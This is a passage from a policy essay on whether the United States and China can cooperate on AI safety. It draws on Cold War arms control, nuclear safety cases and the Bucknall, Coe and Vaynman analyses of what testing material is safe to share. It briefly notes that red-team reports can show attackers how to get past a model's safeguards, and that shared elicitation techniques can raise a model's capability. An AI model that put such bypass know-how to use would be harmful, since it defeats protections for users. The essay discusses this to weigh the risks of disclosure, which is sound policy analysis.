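Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against the latter two. They compare only the risks, so their ranking does not show which area would do the most good. A protocol that only records what everybody already knows reveals nothing new, so it is safe to share but changes little.

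Bucknall and colleagues' favourable view of verification is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's warning, because the first concerns joint research and the second concerns inspection. Engineers can design a power sensor together on chips that neither country considers secret, whereas an inspection puts the sensor into the rival's best data centre. Joint design also means that each side knows how the device works and trusts it more. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

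Restricting the instruments inspectors use could limit what an inspection gives away. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed observation flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An agreement on AI could likewise require a power meter that shows what kind of work a chip is doing but no further detail.

Some safety methods directly increase a model's capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This can teach the model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it also makes it better at following instructions and therefore a better product. A country that shared an improved version of the method would help its rival's companies compete.

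Sharing testing methods can also help others build more capable or more dangerous AI. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best possible performance out of it. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A laboratory that explained a better technique of this kind in a safety seminar would be giving away an advance in AI. A precise measure of a dangerous skill also gives a target to developers who want their models to have that skill.

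Other methods expose weaknesses. To estimate how much damage an AI model could do to a country's electricity supply, researchers need to know how that supply works and where it is vulnerable. An attacker can also learn how to get past a model's safeguards from a report on how testers did it.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities drawn up jointly by specialists who met in Singapore in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion. It names certain verification methods, risk management standards and some risk evaluations as work that benefits everyone and gives competitors little advantage over each other, and it compares this work to the safety information that rival aircraft makers share. It is more open to sharing evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues are, but the difference is small because both would share only selected ones. Tests for false or biased answers are easy to share,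 unlike tests for skill in cyberattack.

### Exchanging tests before release

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent announced in November falls in an area that Bucknall and colleagues find harder. As reported by The Straits Times, his speech did not specify what either side would hand over. After the September talks, he had called it "very important" for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent with each other, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

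If the two governments began with tests of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, the American side could safely share when in a model's development the test takes place, who runs it, how many attempts the model gets, whether it may use the internet, and what result would delay a release. It could also share harmless sample questions about ordinary laboratory work. Both sides could run the test with software that is already public, such as the British AI Security Institute's Inspect, which Bucknall and colleagues think reveals no secrets.

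The Americans would hold back questions whose answers would help a terrorist. They would also keep some harmless questions private, because a developer that trains its model on the questions gets a meaningless high score. They would not share their best methods of drawing out a model's abilities, or results for unreleased models. Sharing full transcripts would also be a problem, because a company distilling American models would want transcripts of a strong model solving difficult tasks.

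China would have similar reasons to withhold its most dangerous test questions and its results for unreleased models. It would also have to decide whether to disclose which agency sees the results and whether that agency can stop a release.

From the exchange, Washington would learn whether Chinese testers measure how much a model helps or, as in older Chinese tests, whether it produces forbidden text. American testers can already download and examine most Chinese models after release, but they lack knowledge of what happens before release. Beijing would learn how American testers decide that a result is serious, which published reports explain only in part. Either side might discover a gap in its own tests.

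Engineers could check that they had understood each other by running the same procedure on the same model. They could use an older model whose weights anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal anything new. If the model answered 60 out of 100 harmless questions correctly for both teams, they would have good reason to think they were measuring the same thing.

But even sharing a score can reveal something. If the Americans reported 75 because they had used a private technique, the Chinese would learn that some technique could add 15 points and might look for it. Each side would therefore prefer to report the score from the plain procedure, and a shared standard based on those scores would understate what a skilled person could get out of a model. The two governments could allow for this by setting the warning level lower than either would use in its private tests.

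## Which came first in earlier rivalries, shared standards or security

The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades trying to limit the dangers they posed to each other, and they too had to decide how much to reveal. Their agreements and failures, along with later American dealings with China over nuclear safety, allow a rough test of the three views. If shared standards must come first, successful agreements should have grown out of a rule or theory that both sides already held. If security must come first, each side should have been able to detect or survive cheating before it signed. If rivals can start talking without either, some useful agreements should have begun that way.

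### The hotline and the navies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to pass through embassies, translators and cipher clerks. To save time, Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio. American negotiators proposed a direct link that December, the two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

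The hotline carried typed messages and was not based on any earlier rule about behaviour in a crisis. The memorandum reserved it for "time of emergency" without defining an emergency. The two governments still had to agree on routes, teleprinters and a cipher. They chose a commercial machine with single-use key tapes, so neither had to reveal its own codes to the other.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet ships following the American fleet could see what the aircraft did. An AI incident channel would have to carry messages like this, but the other side would find them much harder to check.

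The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with accidents between the American and Soviet navies. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. In this case a shared standard came first, since both navies already knew the international rules for preventing collisions, and the agreement required commanders to observe them strictly. It also banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set signals for manoeuvres near each other, and established a yearly meeting of naval officers. American officials later reported far fewer dangerous encounters. Neither navy gained much by cheating, since a collision damages both ships and the crew of the other ship sees any breach at once.

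China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. When American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. A line is therefore not enough if one government refuses contact in protest. The Soviet Union, by contrast, used its hotline with Washington in several crises when relations were bad.

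### A test ban limited to what each side could detect

The governments that signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963 had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. The Cuban crisis, often described as the cause of the treaty, made the American and Soviet leaders keener to agree. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide system of monitoring posts, but this shared technical standard did not bring a treaty. New American data soon suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

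The two governments then argued for years about inspections. By early 1963 Moscow would accept two or three a year and Washington wanted seven. They avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests with its own aircraft and instruments.

The 1963 test ban treaty supports the view that security comes first, because it banned only the tests that each side could detect the other carrying out. It also shows that such a treaty may limit little. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Radioactive fallout decreased, but the arms race did not slow much.

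China refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. As the state furthest behind, China had the least reason to accept a limit that the leading states had written. Chinese state newspapers now make a very similar complaint about American appeals to pace AI development.

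### How a theory reached Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best historical case for putting a common understanding first. It limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. The reasoning was that if one country could shield its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through the shield, and both might be tempted to strike early in a crisis.

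*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces this theory to a network of American scientists and strategists. Adler calls such a network an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares beliefs about what causes a problem and what counts as evidence. By his account, the American government negotiated on the basis of the network's ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty.

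Much of the theory reached Moscow through private meetings. The Pugwash conferences had brought scientists from both blocs together since 1957. According to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences would fail against a determined enemy and set off an arms race. Two of those colleagues, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, held high positions in Soviet science and helped persuade their government. The change was slow, and in 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still told the Americans that defensive weapons saved lives.

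Matthew Evangelista of Cornell University, the leading historian of these contacts, concluded in *Unarmed forces* (1999) that groups working across borders at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. His evidence includes a report drafted in September 1972 by Millionshchikov, who credited Pugwash proposals with six treaties, among them the ABM Treaty, the test ban and the ban on biological weapons. Millionshchikov was reporting on his own movement, so he had reason to overstate its influence. According to notes of a 1994 conversation, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

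In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examined Evangelista's case step by step and reached a more cautious view. Rani thinks it equally likely that Soviet leaders needed the scientists' arguments and that they would have limited missile defences anyway. Where the scientists did matter, they gave leaders another reason for a policy that cost and strategy already favoured. Rani believes Moscow would not have proposed extensive limits without the Pugwash meetings, but that the treaty could have been reached without them, because Moscow might have accepted an American proposal.

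Security was also in place by the time the two governments signed. Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) lists rough equality in nuclear forces and the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy among the conditions that made cooperation possible. Reconnaissance satellites could count launch sites, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with the satellites. Official talks began in November 1969, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them by more than a year. According to a Russian account published by the PIR Center (2021), negotiators took another year and a half to settle on a permanent treaty about missile defence. So the theory came first, then contact between scientists, then rough parity, and finally the negotiations.

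The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The scientists' shared understanding also survived the collapse in relations. After President Ronald Reagan announced a new missile shield in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists advised Moscow against building its own and recommended cheaper countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. The committee also wrote to American physicists, recalling that the Americans had persuaded senior Soviet colleagues in the 1960s that such defences were futile, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*.

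Contact in those years passed on practical advice as well as theories. Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, told his hosts in Moscow in April 1985 that Americans would lose interest in the shield if both countries were cutting their missiles. Moscow had insisted on limits to the shield before any cuts. In 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed a treaty that abolished them and allowed on-site inspections. American and Soviet scientists had meanwhile set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which showed that Moscow could tolerate foreign monitors. Others credit pressure, though Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, dismisses as "conservative mythology" the belief that Reagan's hard line was the vital element in the Soviet collapse. Contact and pressure may both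 have contributed to the treaty, since Gorbachev wanted relief from the cost of the arms race and the scientists had shown him ways to get it.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, came closest to setting a shared standard without security. Most states already accepted a 1925 ban on using such weapons, and the convention extended it to developing, making and keeping them. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

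The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a much larger secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat and admitted the truth only in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. Millionshchikov's report of September 1972 lists the treaty as one of the movement's achievements, though his own government was about to break it.

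Without inspections, Soviet officials also misjudged the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme, but they could have removed one excuse for it.

The American decision fits the security view better than the Soviet one does. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, partly because a country with a large nuclear arsenal hardly needed them. That arsenal also meant it could survive being cheated, so it could accept a ban without verification. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but still cheated, so security against a rival doesn't guarantee that a state will keep a rule.

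### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. By September, states had negotiated a convention requiring them to notify one another of an accident that might send dangerous radiation across a border. The duty to notify depends on the accident's physical effects, so nobody has to judge why it happened.

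Nuclear plant operators went further than their governments. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, with members from both blocs. Engineers first visited one another's plants, and in the early 1990s teams from several countries began detailed reviews. Much of the review method came from the American operators' institute, founded after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

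WANO supports the idea that a working practice among companies can help rivals, since the Americans had one to offer. But Soviet operators did not have to adopt it before joining, and the operators learned it together by visiting plants. The association also needed no security arrangement, because running a power station reveals few military secrets. The operators also had an unusual shared interest, since another accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. Membership does not guarantee safety, as the operator of Japan's Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011, was a member.

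### Locks for a rival's weapons

The theft or accidental launch of a nuclear weapon threatens everyone, so even rivals have a reason to help each other keep their weapons safe. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States sometimes gave such help and sometimes did not, comparing its dealings with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, with its dealings with China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he argues that it depends on the complexity of the technology and on trust. When a device is complex, sharing information does little good unless engineers also work together closely, and then each side risks exposing its secrets.

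The best-known device is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without authorisation. In December 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider similar controls. Telling Moscow that such locks existed did the United States no harm and did not reveal their design. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

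American help to Russia deepened greatly after 1991. American laboratories worked with Russian ones, and the United States paid for better protection of warheads and nuclear material. Russia was then weak and no longer an open enemy. Even so, according to *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, many of the two countries' joint nuclear programmes from the 1990s eventually faltered, and observers often attribute this to high politics and changing national interests. The study instead examines the cooperation's origins in networks of scientists and strategists.

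American and Chinese weapons laboratories exchanged visits on the control of nuclear material in the 1990s, but the United States did not supply China with locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Safer Chinese weapons would still have benefited both countries, but the United States feared what Chinese engineers would learn from its help.

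Work on less sensitive matters could resume later. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as keeping radioactive material from terrorists. The work built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Their rivalry has since derailed official work there, but private experts still use the building. They met there on 28 and 29 July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that co-hosted the talks.

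### The order of events

| Case | Shared rule or idea beforehand | Security for each side | What came first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | None about crises | Nuclear deterrence | Contact, after a crisis | Both used it in later crises |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Experts' plan for monitoring, 1958 | Each could detect the banned tests alone | The plan, but agreement waited for a ban both could monitor | Testing moved underground |
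| ABM Treaty, 1972 | American theory that Soviet scientists took up | Rough parity and satellites | The theory, then contact, then parity | In force for 30 years |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | International collision rules | Each crew saw breaches at once | The rules | Fewer dangerous encounters |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Ban on use, 1925 | Nuclear deterrence, but no inspections | The ban | Secret Soviet programme |
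| WANO, 1989 | American operators' practice | Few secrets at stake | The American practice, then contact | Operators in both blocs review one another |
| Weapon locks, Soviet Union, 1962 | None | Washington kept the design secret | Security | Moscow learned the idea |
| Weapon safety, China, 1990s | Little | Fear of espionage | Contact, without trust | Exchanges ended in 1999 |

Security mattered most in agreements that limited weapons. The two limits that lasted, on tests and on missile defences, covered things each side could watch for itself. The limit on biological weapons had no checks, and the Soviet Union broke it. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account, since the two lasting limits needed no inspectors on a rival's territory.

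Security mattered less for agreements about accidents. The two countries agreed on the hotline within months, without a standard or any new means of checking, and the naval agreement relied on what the crews could see. Bucknall and colleagues give two general reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology: to manage risks that no single country can handle and to avoid unintended escalation. Both reasons apply to these agreements, and a state gains little by cheating on them.

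Shared standards helped in most cases but rarely decided the outcome. The 1958 monitoring plan did not produce a test ban, and the 1925 ban did not stop the Soviet biological programme. The collision rules worked well because neither navy had much reason to break them. The ABM Treaty is the main exception, because a common theory made limiting missile defences seem sensible to governments that would otherwise have wanted more of them.

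The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements both when one side had a large lead and when neither did. When they signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had more than five times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. They signed the ABM Treaty when they were close to level. The American lead was largest in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It offered to give the bomb up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, but Moscow refused and built its own.

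### Failures that leave little trace

These cases are a biased sample, because successful agreements leave treaty texts, annual meetings and proud participants, while failed talks leave a few files and talks that nobody proposed leave no record. Readers of Rani's study raised this objection because the study examines what is probably the most successful series of private talks. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much such talks can achieve at best. That is a fair aim, but the ABM Treaty is not evidence of what scientists' meetings normally achieve.

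In late 1958, Western governments sent technical experts to a conference on surprise attack in Geneva. The experts expected, in the words of a historian quoted by Adler, to "convince the Easterners by logical argument". The Soviet delegation wanted to discuss troop levels and politics, and the conference broke up after about six weeks. The official American and Chinese talks on AI in 2024 went wrong in nearly the same way. But many of the ideas about stability from the late 1950s reached Moscow over the next decade, so the Geneva conference can't be counted as a complete failure.

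Secrecy distorts the record further. The world learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme because insiders talked and the Soviet state collapsed. A violation by a state that did not collapse might still be unknown. Secrecy can also hide successes, since a phone call that calmed an admiral in time would probably not appear in any history.

### How far the cases apply to AI

In the Cold War, governments owned the weapons and commanded the navies. Private companies build frontier AI, so an American or Chinese promise is only as reliable as the government's control over its developers. The closest precedent is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), but nuclear power companies seldom compete for the same customers, while AI developers do. The nuclear companies also all feared another accident.

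AI also changes faster than the nuclear agreements developed. The ABM Treaty came more than ten years after the theory behind it, and the naval agreement came four years after the first American proposal. The hotline took about six months from proposal to signature. Judging by these times, a warning line for AI incidents is possible before the technology has changed much, but a limit that depends on persuading the other country's experts may come too late.

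Negotiators also lack a common measure. States could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and a silo stayed the same for years. A count of AI chips becomes less useful each year as algorithms improve, and nobody has agreed how to count models. A dangerous model can look like a commercial one, much as a weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant. The Biological Weapons Convention may therefore be a closer parallel for limits on AI development than the missile treaties, and it is the least encouraging case in the table.

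Ding's distinction applies differently to software. American engineers would have had to visit China's weapons laboratories to help fit the locks. A safety tool for AI is mostly code, which a rival can copy without much help, so sharing a finished tool is easier. But a leak also does more damage, because a stolen model can be used immediately, while a stolen warhead design still needs a factory.

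The follower can also learn from the leader in a new way. Soviet spies stole American designs, but Soviet physicists could not improve a warhead by querying an American warhead. Chinese developers can use distillation to improve their models by training them on the answers American models give. Washington therefore has more room to hold back than Kennedy had, but Beijing has a reason to oppose any limit on access.

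Evangelista has other reasons to doubt that the Soviet experience applies to China. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, so Moscow wanted relief from the arms race. China's economy is large and has been growing relative to the American one. American and Soviet scientists rarely met, which made their meetings more important, whereas Chinese and American researchers meet all the time. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet ones had, and whether disputes over trade or human rights would get in the way, as the war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasions did.

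Both sides in the missile talks also came to accept a theory of stability, but no such shared theory exists for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the researcher Boudreaux, who thinks a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means and why restraint would benefit them all. The closest candidate, deterrence by sabotage, comes from American authors, and no Chinese official has endorsed it.
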